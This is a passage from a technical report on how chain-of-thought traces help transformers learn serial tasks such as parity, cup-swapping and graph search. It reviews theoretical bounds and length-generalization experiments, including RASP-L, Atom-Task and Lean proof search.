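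An answer can depend on every bit without the model having to write a step for each one. To check whether all bits are 1, for example, a single attention head can detect a 0, so the model needs no written trace.

For tasks with a fixed number of states, Amiri and colleagues found no middle ground. Either the task is in AC$^0$ and needs no trace, or its trace must grow at least in proportion to the input. Since composing permutations of five objects is outside AC$^0$, the cup game needs the longer kind. The bounds for other problems also grow at least in proportion to the input:

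| Problem | Trace needed | Best known trace |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of $n$ bits (the coin problem) | Proportional to $n$ | Proportional to $n$ |
| Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers | Proportional to $n$ | Proportional to $n \log n$ |
| Median of $n$ numbers | Proportional to $n$ | Proportional to $n$ |
| Path in a network with $E$ links and $V$ points | Proportional to $E \log V$ | Proportional to $E \log V$ |

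A model can still shorten its trace by a constant factor. When Amiri and colleagues trained models on the coin problem with up to 500 bits, writing every second or third intermediate result worked about as well as writing all of them, but sparser traces failed. Skipping intermediate results also makes each step harder to learn. In the game with five labelled cups, a step that covers two swaps has 12,000 cases (120 cup orders × 100 sequences of two swaps), and one that covers three has 120,000.

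The coin problem lies within TC$^0$, so a single pass can solve it in principle, but transformers that answer directly have trouble learning it for long inputs. A trace can therefore help even when it isn't theoretically necessary. The lower bounds cover only hard attention and worst-case inputs, so it is unknown whether ordinary attention allows much shorter traces that a model could still learn.

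### Dots and loops

Writing dots before the answer gives a model extra passes but no record of its results, and it didn't help in Wei and colleagues' experiments. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that dots can help with some problems, though not with serial ones.

One task was to decide whether a list of digit groups contains three that add up to zero in every column, ignoring carries. For example, 14, 35 and 61 qualify, because 1 + 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 + 1 both end in 0. A model can add one pair of groups at each dot, then use the next layer to check whether a third group completes the sum. It can process all the pairs at once because none depends on another. A small transformer with four layers reached 100% on this task with dots and failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. On a second task, which involved matching pairs in a disguised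 list, it reached 94% with dots. The models learned to use dots only when their training traces split the work into independent pieces, not when later steps in the traces depended on earlier ones.

More dots make the network wider but no deeper. Even if the number of dots grows as a fixed power of $n$, the model stays within TC$^0$, because the dots only lengthen the input to the same number of layers. In the cup game, the model needs the order after the second swap to work out the third, and a dot can't carry that order back to the first layer. Amiri and colleagues proved a sharper result for the coin problem under hard attention. A trace made only of dots would have to grow faster than any fixed power of $n$, whereas a trace with real intermediate results grows in proportion to $n$.

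Newer language models do benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's score on adding two recalled facts from 21.1% to 24.1%, and that counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's score from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came after the question. These gains are modest and the problems have very few steps, so the results fit the view that filler adds parallel computation.

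A network can also add serial steps without writing text, by sending its vectors through the same layers again. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained such a looped model on games of 2 to 10 swaps with five objects, with one loop per swap. On 11 to 19 swaps it got the full final order right 90.6% of the time, against 28.1% for a fixed-depth model that used similar compute. A larger looped model reached 35.1% on 20 to 40 swaps, but beyond 40 all the models were close to guessing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, handled much longer games by training each loop to produce the order after exactly one more swap, and by rescaling the vectors after each loop to keep their size constant. Their model trained on at most 32 moves and was 95.5% accurate on 512. Without the rescaling, models in a related test failed at little more than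 twice the trained length. Like a written trace, looping therefore needs a step that stays the same however often the model repeats it. Wang and colleagues also trained the same underlying language model to write the full order after every move. It was perfect within the trained lengths, but on 512 moves it scored 0.8%, about what guessing among 120 orders would give. The construction for the cups shows that a transformer can express the written method at any length, but here training on short games did not produce a version that worked on long ones.

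## Learning the step rather than a shortcut

The constructions so far use weights chosen by hand, whereas training has to find them. It starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error on a batch of examples. This works if a network that is slightly closer to the right method also makes slightly fewer errors. On some tasks, a half-right method does no better than guessing. Gradient descent then has no useful direction in which to move the weights, or it learns a weaker pattern that does lower the error. Whether the second premise holds depends on which partial methods lower the error on the way to the right one.

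### Parity and the missing early signal

In this problem, 100 coins lie in a row, and the learner must predict whether the number of heads among ten secretly chosen coins is even. Unlike in the earlier coin problem, the learner has to work out which coins count. Nine of the ten coins give no information about the answer, because the tenth is equally likely to make the number of heads odd or even.

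Write tails as +1 and heads as −1. For a chosen set $S$, the answer is then the product $y_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$. Let $g(x)$ be the amount by which the network's output on the row $x$ changes when one weight changes slightly. With squared error, the only part of the gradient that depends on the answer is proportional to the average of $y_S(x)\,g(x)$ over all rows. The products for different sets are uncorrelated, so $g$ can't match many of them at once:

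$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[y_S(x)\,g(x)]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]$$

There are about 17 trillion sets of ten coins, so for a typical set the signal is at most about a four-millionth of the size of $g$ on a single example. Chance variation between examples hides the signal unless the learner averages over trillions of examples.

Now suppose the training data also include the running product of the chosen coins, defined by $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_i = y_{i-1}x_i$. The tenth entry depends on only two tokens, the ninth entry and the tenth chosen coin. Neither token predicts it alone, but the 100 coins and nine earlier entries form fewer than 6,000 pairs, so the signal for the right pair is large enough to find.

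Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved this for a one-layer transformer, extending work by Wies and colleagues (2022) on recurrent networks. If training scores only the answer, any gradient method with finite precision needs many iterations to learn parity. If training also scores the running products and uses teacher forcing, a single gradient update is enough. Without teacher forcing, the network can still learn parity efficiently if extra training data let it check its intermediate steps.

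### Globality and the cycle task

The calculation for parity relies on a secret choice among many sets. Many tasks have no such secret, and yet their answers also depend on many inputs at once. Abbe and colleagues therefore defined a measure for any task, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that give some usable information about the answer, when the learner also knows how often each token occurs in the input:

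$$\mathrm{glob} = \min\{|S| : I(X_S, \hat{P}_X;\, Y) \ge n^{-c} \text{ for some constant } c\}$$

Here $X_S$ stands for the tokens at the positions in $S$, $\hat{P}_X$ for the token counts and $Y$ for the answer. The mutual information $I$ measures how much $X_S$ and $\hat{P}_X$ together reduce uncertainty about $Y$. The counts don't add to the globality because a transformer can average over its whole input without knowing which positions matter. Parity over ten hidden coins out of 100 has a globality of ten. If all 100 coins mattered, the number of heads would determine the answer, and the model would not need to find the relevant coins.

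Their main example is the cycle task. The input is a shuffled list of links, such as

```
a>x  n>y  q>a  t>n  y>t  x>q
```

and the question is whether a path leads from a to t. These links form two loops, a–x–q and n–y–t, so the answer is no. In general, $2n$ points form either two loops of $n$ points, with one of the two queried points in each, or a single loop of $2n$ points, with the queried points on opposite sides. Any $n - 1$ links are too few to close a loop of $n$ or to connect opposite points. They look the same in both cases, so a learner has to read at least $n$ links before anything correlates with the answer.

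Abbe and colleagues trained transformers of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task, with 512 new examples in each iteration, and counted the iterations needed to reach 95% accuracy. The number of iterations rose roughly exponentially with $n$. For $n$ of 7 or more, the smallest model did not learn the task within 100,000 iterations, or about 51 million examples. A lack of layers is unlikely to explain the failure, because a graph with $n = 7$ has only 14 points, and joining short paths into longer ones would cover eight links in three rounds.

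The random network of 24 points described earlier has a much lower globality. A point with many links is more likely to have a path to another point, so a few tokens are enough to give gradient descent an early signal. Training took only about 2,000 iterations, but the signal seems to have led the model to the link-counting shortcut. Low globality makes it likely that a model learns something, but what it learns may be a shortcut.

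### Traces with and without supervision

A network could in principle invent useful intermediate steps by itself, but this is hard to learn when training scores only the answer. Each token in the trace it writes before answering then counts as good only if it makes the answer more accurate. With random initial weights, the trace is a jumble of symbols, and the network still needs information from at least $n$ links to turn the input and the jumble into a correct answer. Changing one symbol doesn't help, so training has the same problem with the trace as with the answer. Abbe and colleagues expect training to fail even if it tries every alternative for each written token, lets the network finish the trace, and compares the errors.

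A supervised trace for the example above follows the links from the first point, `a>x>q>a`, and then gives the answer 0, because the path has returned to `a` without meeting `t`. To write the next point, the network only has to find the link that starts at the last one. With this trace, the task has a globality of 3 for any $n$, and transformers learned it easily in the experiments. Supervision helps because each written point now has its own correct value, so a network that gets one of them right makes fewer errors even if its final answer is wrong.

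Some of these claims have proofs and others don't:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The cycle task has a globality of at least $n$ | Proved |
| Transformers can efficiently learn to beat guessing exactly when globality stays constant as inputs grow | Conjecture, with support from experiments |
| Gradient descent fails on a variant of the cycle task with three loops | Proved for an idealised transformer |
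| An unsupervised trace doesn't change this | Proved for the same variant, conjectured in general |
| Supervised traces reduce globality to 2 for parity and 3 for the cycle task | Proved |
| Transformers learn both tasks from such traces | Found in experiments |

The theorem about unsupervised traces applies to an idealised transformer that starts from random weights and marks positions with random vectors. It therefore doesn't cover reinforcement learning on a language model that has already learned to write some useful steps and sometimes reach the correct answer through sound reasoning.

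Even a supervised trace doesn't guarantee that the model learns a step it can repeat. In another experiment, Abbe and colleagues kept the graph at 24 points but trained on searches of 6 steps and tested on searches of 12. The model soon became perfect on the training problems but failed on the longer searches, because it had also learned the number of steps used in training. An inductive scratchpad, which shows the model only the question and the latest state, allowed it to handle searches with more steps than it was trained on.

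### When correct histories teach the wrong step

The path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024, is a case where supervising every token makes learning harder. Several arms lead out from a start point, and the model has to write the route along the arm that ends at a given target. Suppose the correct route is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. The only real decision is the first step, to 12, which requires tracing the arm back from the target, 2. After that, the model can find each point by looking up the link from the previous one.

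Under teacher forcing, the model always sees the correct earlier points, so it can predict 6, 59 and 2 by looking up one link at a time, without tracing the arm back. Only predicting 12, which depends on several links at once, trains the skill that the task needs. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that a standard transformer fails to learn this skill even with two arms and nine points in total, and does no better than picking an arm at random.

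Frydenlund then hid or replaced some of the earlier points during training. If 12 is hidden, the model has to work out 6 by going two links back from the target. If 6 is hidden too, it can find 59 by going back one link. These smaller problems lead up to the decision at the start. With them, the transformer learned the task on small graphs, though it struggled as the arms grew longer or more numerous. Frydenlund takes this as evidence that the failure comes from how the task sets up its supervision rather than from next-token prediction itself. A trace that ran backwards from the target would also remove the difficulty, since every entry would then need only one link. Supervising each step restores the early signal only if each step is small in the order the model writes them.

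### How much data a shared step needs

Suppose each step does give a usable signal. The amount of data then depends on whether all steps use the same function. Joshi and colleagues get their logarithmic bound by counting. Take $m$ traces of $T$ tokens, each token 0 or 1. They contain $mT$ prefixes, the stretches of text that come before each token. If the family of candidate functions has VC dimension $d$, meaning that $d$ is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every combination of outputs, it can behave in at most

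$$\left(\frac{e\,mT}{d}\right)^d$$

different ways on these prefixes. The number of traces needed depends on the logarithm of this quantity, so $T$ enters only as $\log T$. If training shows only answers, the learner must also consider every text that a function might write on the way. There can be about $2^T$ of these for each problem, and the logarithm turns that into a factor of $T$. This is a worst case. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for learning from answers alone, almost any rate of growth between constant and linear can occur, depending on the family.

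For some families, a learner that returns a single function consistent with all its training traces can still need a number of traces that grows with $\log T$, because one mistake anywhere makes the whole trace wrong. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, remove this dependence by training several functions on random resamples of the traces and taking a majority vote on each token. The functions tend to err at different steps, so the majority can be right at every step even if no single function is. For 3,000 steps and a 1% chance of failure, 20 functions are enough. The number of traces needed is then proportional to $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon$, the same as for learning to predict a single token.

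Traces also reduce the computation needed to find the function, which Joshi and colleagues consider perhaps the biggest advantage of traces. They studied functions that output 1 if a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits passes a threshold. With full traces, each token gives one linear condition on the weights, and linear programming solves these conditions efficiently. With answers alone, a number of examples that doesn't depend on $T$ contains enough information, but no efficient algorithm can find a good predictor if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, such as that nobody can efficiently invert the RSA encryption function. The globality results describe a similar gap, where the examples determine the answer but training can't find the rule.

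Joshi and colleagues also constructed a family of functions that can imitate any program of a given length. The number of traces needed to learn a program then depends on the program's length and hardly at all on how long it runs. A short program can run for millions of steps, so the reduction also needs the number of traces to stay nearly independent of running time.

Yang and colleagues analysed a different case, in which each step has its own function. Their transformer learns from worked examples in its prompt. Within its layers, it fits a separate predictor for each step of the trace by gradient descent, then chains the predictors together. Their result that the hardest step sets the difficulty applies to a fixed number of steps, and the transformer in their construction gets deeper as that number grows. A version without intermediate steps can't learn parity over a hidden subset, however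 many examples it gets, because its predictors can't represent the function well enough. In experiments with existing language models, accuracy rose as the hardest step became easier, regardless of how complex the whole task was.

*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) compares shared and separate rules, again for examples in a prompt. It treats a trace as a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. The learner counts which state most often follows each state. From 20 traces of ten steps, it gets 200 observations of the rule if every step shares it, but only 20 of each rule if every step has its own. Under some conditions on how well the traces cover the states, a shared rule therefore reduces the number of traces needed by a factor of about $T$, the number of steps per trace, while this reduction is not guaranteed for separate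 rules.

Written steps can still help when the rules differ, because noise builds up along a chain. Take a rule that keeps a two-valued state with probability 0.9 and flips it otherwise. After one step, the probabilities of the two outcomes differ by 0.8, but after ten steps they differ by only $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. The number of samples needed to identify the more likely outcome grows with the inverse square of this difference, so learning the ten-step result directly would take about 55 times as many samples as learning one step, all else being equal.

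In the cup game, a step function that takes the swap as input can pool evidence from different swaps, which a learner that only counted which cup order follows which couldn't do.

### From step errors to the final answer

These results for shared functions mostly assume that some function in the family is perfect, which a real network may never reach. Liang and colleagues drop this assumption, and their bound on the final loss shows what remains. The argument looks at the first error in a trace. If the final answer is wrong, some step must have gone wrong first, and up to that point the model had written everything correctly. It therefore made its first error from a correct state, which is the situation that teacher forcing measures. If $p_i$ is the chance of an error at step $i$ from the correct state, then

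$$\Pr[\text{wrong answer}] \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T$$

What happens after the first error doesn't matter, because the bound already treats the whole trace as lost.

The expected loss at step $i$, $R_i$, bounds the chance of an error there, $p_i$. The model writes the token to which it gives the highest probability, so if it writes a wrong one, the correct token had a probability of at most one half and a loss of at least $\log 2$. Averaged over the $k$ tokens of a step, that is at least $(\log 2)/k$, so $p_i$ is at most $kR_i/\log 2$. If the loss on an answer can't exceed $B$, the factor in front of the sum is $Bk/\log 2$, which depends on the number of tokens in a step but not on the number of steps.

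The sum can still grow with $T$. If every step has the same expected loss, doubling the number of steps doubles the sum. Liang and colleagues constructed a task in which every step error reaches the final answer, and the final loss in that task grows in proportion to the sum. No argument that uses only single-step losses can improve on this in general.

Training also has only a limited number of examples. Suppose it uses $n$ examples for each of the $T$ steps and chooses the function with the lowest total loss on them. With fixed model dimensions, the bound becomes

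$$R_{\text{task}} \le Ck\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i^\star + \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}}\right)\right]$$

where $C = B/\log 2$ and $R_i^\star$ is the loss at step $i$ of the function in the family that does best over all the steps. The last term covers estimation error, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. If each step were analysed alone, its estimation error would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $T$ of them would add up to $T/\sqrt{n}$. One shared function can use all $nT$ examples, which reduces the error per step to about $1/\sqrt{nT}$ and the total to $\sqrt{T/n}$. With 100 steps and 10,000 examples per step, this is 0.1 instead of 1, before constants.

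The saving assumes that the data grow with the number of steps. With a fixed total of $N$ examples, each step gets $n = N/T$, and the estimation term becomes $T/\sqrt{N}$, which is linear in $T$ again. Liang and colleagues also constructed a case in which this training method can't avoid the $\sqrt{T/n}$ term when $T \le n$. More data can shrink that term but can't remove the losses $R_i^\star$ of an imperfect family, which still add up over a long problem.

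### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees for learning from traces assume that the steps in the training data are correct. Joshi and colleagues, for example, require one function in the family to reproduce every training trace exactly. Reinforcement learning that scores only the answer doesn't meet this condition, because a model can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Liang and colleagues exclude this kind of training from their theory.

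Someone also has to know how to divide the problem into steps. The running product for parity and the path for the cycle task both come from people who already knew how to solve those tasks. Abbe and colleagues point out that a suitable trace exists in principle for any problem in P, because a trace could imitate a Turing machine and so divide the problem into steps of low globality. But their results on unsupervised traces suggest that a model trained from scratch on answers alone won't find it. They also acknowledge that someone who fully knows the method doesn't need a network to learn it, except as a basis for learning other things.

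Finally, the training steps have to resemble those of the long problem, or the bound needs its extra term for the mismatch. Five-swap games from random starting orders include the cup orders that a forty-swap game produces, but training on them never requires the model to find the latest order and the next swap in a text as long as a forty-swap game.

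## Experiments that trained on short problems and tested on longer ones

Nye and colleagues trained scratchpad models on sums of up to eight digits, and the models had some success on sums of nine and ten digits. Anil and colleagues call this extension modest. They describe the same paper's results on polynomials and program execution as strong, but only on problems like those in training. Their own experiments used a much larger gap between training and test lengths.

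### Parity and Boolean programs

Anil and colleagues used two tasks. One was parity, with a row of bits in place of coins. In the other, the model reads a short Python program in which every line sets a variable to true or false, and gives the value that the last line sets. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) several versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, ranging from 244 million to 64 billion parameters.

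Models trained without traces on rows of 10 to 21 bits and programs of 3 to 8 lines were nearly perfect at those lengths, but got rapidly worse on longer rows (up to 40 bits) and longer programs (up to 19 lines). Larger models did no better. As a control, the researchers trained another model on programs with shuffled lines, so it could not learn to run them in order. It did about as well on longer programs as the models trained on intact ones, so those models had probably not learned to run a program line by line either.

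In a variant of the parity task, every row had 30 bits, and the training rows had between 10 and 20 ones. The model was always right within that range. Outside it, the model's answer depended only on whether the row was mostly ones or mostly zeros, and its average accuracy was no better than chance. Accuracy at the trained lengths is also a poor guide to accuracy on longer problems. Models trained on the same data to nearly the same loss performed very differently on long rows, depending on settings such as the learning rate.

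The researchers then added traces, in which the model writes the running parity after each bit. For the row 1 1 0 1 1, the trace is 1 0 0 1 0. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, so this is the simplest form of the reduction. The fine-tuned models were accurate at the trained lengths but deteriorated at longer ones, much as they had without traces.

Anil and colleagues suspected two causes for the errors on longer rows. Training on short problems might not teach the model to handle long distances in the text, or it might teach the model to stop too early. To rule out both, they padded every problem with dummy tokens, so that all texts had the same length and the bit the model needed was always the same distance away. This helped, but large errors remained.

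The pattern of errors pointed to another cause. In a row longer than any in training, the model went wrong even in the early entries of the trace, which it got right in short rows. The number of steps it had already taken could not explain this. What had changed was the amount of other text around the bit it needed. The researchers therefore hid everything irrelevant to each step. For the fourth entry of the trace above, the model saw only this:

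```
row:    x x x 1 x
trace:  x x 0
```

With this masking, the model was perfect on longer rows. Irrelevant bits in the row did more harm than old entries in the trace. The model had learned to combine a bit with the running parity but not to find the right bit in a longer row, so the third premise failed while the first two held. The masking helps explain the failure more than it fixes it, because whoever hides the other tokens has already found the right bit for the model.

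### Worked examples in the prompt

Anil and colleagues got a different result by prompting a model without fine-tuning it. They rewrote parity as sentences about people who flip a coin or don't, numbered the steps, and put a few short worked examples in the prompt. A LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters extended the pattern from examples of three flips to traces of 20 steps, with accuracy well above chance.

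They also combined the two methods by fine-tuning the model with worked examples in every input. On coin flips, this model's error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the trace. Compared with no fine-tuning, fine-tuning without the examples raised accuracy on shorter problems but lowered it on the longest ones. On the Python programs, however, worked examples made little difference, and the fine-tuned models again failed at longer lengths.

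Anil and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the model could already follow coin flips over many steps but had to learn to run the programs from short examples. To test this, they put the coin task in an artificial format that the original model handled badly, and fine-tuning with examples then failed on longer problems too. If they are right, the success with prompting is only weak evidence that short problems teach a repeatable step.

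### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues, who trained the counting model described earlier, asked why models can handle longer inputs than they were trained on for some tasks but not others. Their answer uses RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what a transformer can compute in one pass. RASP has no loops, and each operation corresponds to something that attention or a feed-forward network can do. RASP-L is a version restricted to operations that should be easy to learn. Its numbers are small integers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the text.

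According to the conjecture, a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on short problems is likely to succeed on longer ones if three conditions hold:

1. One transformer can produce the correct next token at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can do so.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer problems.

The conjecture is based on the idea that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data. It links this report's first two premises, because it implies that training is likely to find a step that is simple for a transformer to compute.

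Two copying tasks look almost identical to a person, but models generalized to longer lists on only one of them. To copy a list in which every symbol is different, a model can look up the symbol it has just written and write the one that follows it in the original. This takes a few lines of RASP-L, and models trained on lists of up to 40 symbols copied lists of 50 perfectly. If the list contains only two symbols, each occurs many times and the lookup fails. The model would have to calculate its position instead, and models trained on this task did not generalize to longer lists.

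Parity without a trace has no simple RASP-L program, and models did no better than chance on rows five or more bits longer than in training. Zhou and colleagues then designed a trace to fit the language. They put a label before each bit, and the model writes the label of each 1 followed by the running parity, with + for even and − for odd:

```
a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0 > + c - d +
```

After writing "c −", the model finds c in the row, looks for the next 1, copies its label, d, and changes the sign. It doesn't need d's numerical position in the row. Some models trained on rows of up to 30 bits had perfect accuracy on rows of 50 bits, as did all the models trained on rows of up to 40.

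The fine-tuned LaMDA models had failed at this task. The labels let the model find the next bit by matching symbols, which addresses the problem that the masking experiment exposed. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Zhou and colleagues trained small models from scratch, put several problems in each training text and shifted them around so that the models practised the step at every position. They also extended the length by only a quarter, whereas Anil and colleagues roughly doubled it.

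Addition tests the third condition. When the digits were labelled and the answer was written from the last digit to the first, most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits correctly solved all the 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. When the answer is written in the usual order, its first digit can depend on a carry that starts at the last digits, and the models failed these sums completely. Random sums rarely contain long carries, so a program that ignores long carries fits the training data well. When the researchers chose training sums with carries of every length, models that wrote the answer in the usual order also worked on longer sums.

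### When a trace makes the task harder

A trace can also replace an easy task with harder ones. Zhou and colleagues trained models to find the most common symbol in a list. A transformer can do this well in a single pass, and some models trained on lists of up to 10 symbols were still right about half the time on lists of 60. The researchers then had models go through the symbols in sorted order before answering, which seems natural to a person but takes a more complicated RASP-L program than the task itself. Models with this trace learned more slowly and did much worse on lists of 50 than models without it, even when only the final answer was scored. Listing the symbols in order of appearance, which requires no sorting, had a similar effect.

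According to the conjecture, how well a trace works depends on its hardest token. In a good format, the trace contains whatever the next step needs, each step follows from what is already written, and the model can find its place by matching symbols rather than counting positions. Inductive scratchpads and Turing programs are more general formats designed for similar purposes.

The conjecture has made some correct predictions, such as those about the traces for parity and for the most common symbol. But people have to find the short programs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the shortest one is probably intractable, so nobody can be sure that the training data rule out every shortcut. They also can't predict how far a model will generalize to longer problems, and they don't claim that the trained network contains the program.

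### Atom-Task

Liang and colleagues' string operations make up a benchmark called Atom-Task. Each problem gives a string of Greek letters and a list of operations to apply in order. The five possible operations are reversing the string, swapping the letters in fixed pairs, doubling every letter, removing repeated neighbours, and moving the first letter to the end. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on training sets of about 5,000 steps each. A set contained 5,000 single-step problems, 1,666 three-step chains, or a mixture of three-step and five-step chains. The five-step chains used at most two different operations. Each test had 500 new problems, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

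| Training problems | Trace | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Single steps | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Three and five steps | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

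With traces, the model got most nine-step problems right, while without them it got almost all of them wrong. The model trained on single steps practised every operation and saw as many steps as the others, but it got only 22.3% of nine-step problems right. Unlike models trained on three-step chains, it had never had to continue from its own last line and pick the next operation from a list. This suggests that the model has to learn to link steps as well as to carry them out.

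Even after training on three-step problems, the model was less accurate on later steps than on early ones. If accuracy per step had stayed at the level implied by the three-step score, the model would have solved 98% of the nine-step problems instead of 79.3%. One likely reason is that the doubling operation can make strings in a long chain longer than any in training. Adding more three-step training data improved accuracy most on longer problems. With a tenth of the data, the model solved 91.9% of three-step problems and 58.7% of seven-step problems. With all of it, the model solved 99.3% and 88.9%.

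In another experiment, the training data included four of the five operations in both single-step problems and longer chains, but the fifth only in single-step problems. On nine-step problems that could include all five, the model scored between 66.7% and 87.1%, depending on which operation was limited to single steps in training. It scored lowest when that operation was doubling. The model had therefore learned a way of linking steps that also worked for an operation absent from the training chains.

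The same models served as the baseline for the test described earlier, in which leaving the current string and the remaining operations out of the trace lowered seven-step accuracy from 85.4% to 67.6%. At five steps, the longest chains in the training data, the gap was only about two points (91.6% against 89.3%). Within the trained range, a model can make up for a missing part of the state, perhaps by working out its place from the question, but this mostly stopped working on longer chains. The size of the drop is uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs. The test also doesn't show which piece of information mattered more, because the researchers removed both together.

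The theory behind these experiments assumes that the training steps are correct, but the models still did well when some were wrong. Liang and colleagues corrupted up to 20% of the steps by deleting or scrambling two of the four parts of each corrupted step, and accuracy on seven-step problems stayed at about 90%. This may have done little harm because random errors have no pattern to learn. A consistent mistake in the traces could do more.

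### Broad problems and deep ones

In Atom-Task, each operation has one result and the chain never branches. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) studied problems that can branch. Their models had to decide whether statements in propositional logic, such as "*p* implies *p* or *q*", are always true. The traces were proofs written for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and they included dead ends and the steps back out of them. The researchers fine-tuned models from three families on statements with proofs of median length or shorter, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

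They describe a set of problems by its depth, which is the number of proof states the search passes through, and its breadth, which is the number of different statements of a given size. A broad, shallow set is shaped like a boule, a round loaf, and a narrow, deep one like a baguette. The table gives the accuracy of the largest Qwen2.5-Coder models they could train on each set.

| Set of statements | Shape | With trace | Without trace |
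|---|---|---|---|
| All of propositional logic | Broad, shallow | 88.3% | 78.6% |
| Statements using only "implies" | Broad, shallow | 76.4% | 34.8% |
| Is *p* in a list joined by "or"? | Narrow | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow, very deep | 36.6% | 83.4% |

A pigeonhole problem asks, for instance, whether some pigeons must share a hole when each can use only certain holes. Proofs of such statements can be exponentially long. The traces greatly reduced the model's accuracy on these problems. In 49.4% of cases, it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens without giving an answer, which counted as an error. When it did answer, it was right only about 72% of the time.

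Some of the differences have other causes. In the "implies" set, 99% of the training statements were true but only 14% of the test statements were, which penalises a model that has learned to answer "true". If true and false statements count equally, the advantage of traces in that set shrinks from about 42 points to between 8 and 11, though the direction of the difference stays the same in all four sets. The pigeonhole set contains only 36 basic problems, each written with every possible arrangement of brackets. Rearranging the brackets doesn't change the answer, so a model without traces might do well by recognising a problem it has already seen. Correct answers also did not always come from correct traces. In a sample from the "implies" set, only 39% of the correct answers followed a trace that passed the Lean checks.

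Tong and colleagues found a similar reversal in a much simpler task, where they could analyse the cause. Symbols are arranged in separate chains, and a one-layer transformer has to say whether one symbol leads to another. It trains on pairs that are close together and is tested on pairs further apart. The trace lists every symbol in the second symbol's chain. If the first symbol belongs to that chain, it appears twice in the text, so the model only has to detect the repetition. This works equally well at any distance, so adding more chains did not hurt the model with traces, while the model without traces got worse. But in a longer chain, one repeated symbol makes up a smaller share of the text and is harder to detect. To stay accurate when chains doubled in length, the model with traces needed vectors about four times as long, while the model without traces needed vectors twice as long.

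The result for deep problems limits the claim that traces help most when a task has many steps, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that traces work by repeating an easy step. A proof search has to keep track of which branches it has tried, and on the pigeonhole problems it can become very long. The model seems to struggle there mainly because the texts are long and it fails to finish, which bears on the third and sixth premises. The experiment doesn't show whether the model could carry out each proof step correctly if given the right information.

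### How far the models got

The distances are hard to compare, because a bit, an operation and a proof step are different amounts of work.

| Task | Longest in training | Tested at | With trace | Without trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (Nye and colleagues) | 8 digits | 9 and 10 digits | Some success | Not compared here |
| Parity, fine-tuned (Anil and colleagues) | About 20 bits | Up to 40 bits | Rapid decline | Rapid decline |
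| Coin flips, prompted (Anil and colleagues) | Examples of 3 flips | 20 flips | Well above chance | Not compared here |
| Counting (Zhou and colleagues) | 60 numbers | 150 numbers | Nearly perfect | Does not apply |
| Parity with labels (Zhou and colleagues) | 40 bits | 50 bits | 100% | Chance |
| Atom-Task (Liang and colleagues) | 3 steps | 9 steps | 79.3% | 5.1% |
| Pigeonhole problems (Tong and colleagues) | Median proof length | Longer proofs | 36.6% | 83.4% |

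Models succeeded on longer problems, but only modestly longer ones. Training on 40 bits gave perfect accuracy on parity at 50 bits, and the longest chains in Atom-Task had nine steps. Given the results in the table, accuracy could still collapse at greater lengths, as it did on cup games of 512 moves. The format of the trace also mattered at least as much as having one, so a task that fails with one format might still work with another.

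For Qwen3-4B and LaMDA, "longest in training" means the longest problem in fine-tuning, since their earlier training may have included longer ones. Only experiments that train models from scratch, such as those by Zhou and colleagues, isolate the effect of training on short problems, but their models are small and were trained on nothing else.

Small synthetic tasks make the reduction easy to test because their designers know the state and the steps and can generate as many short problems as they like. Longer problems in mathematics or programming often need a fact or method that the short ones didn't, and the people who write them may not know in advance what the solver will have to remember.

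Liang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on 30,000 worked solutions to word problems, which raised its GSM8K score from 64.4% to 79.2%. Training on answers alone lowered it to 19.4%. When they selected training problems with an unusual number of steps for GSM8K, the score was 79.5%. But this selection included unusually long problems as well as unusually short ones, and the training problems came from the same family as the test. The results therefore show that training on worked solutions helps with ordinary word problems, but not that a model trained only on short problems can solve long ones.

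## Keeping the whole state in the text and finding it again

In rows longer than those in training, Anil and colleagues' fine-tuned models often read the wrong bit. They made no errors once the researchers hid everything that a step didn't need, so the text had contained the state, but attention had not found it. The third premise requires both that the text contain the whole state and that the model find it. These requirements conflict, because a trace that records more leaves more text to search.

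### What a line has to contain

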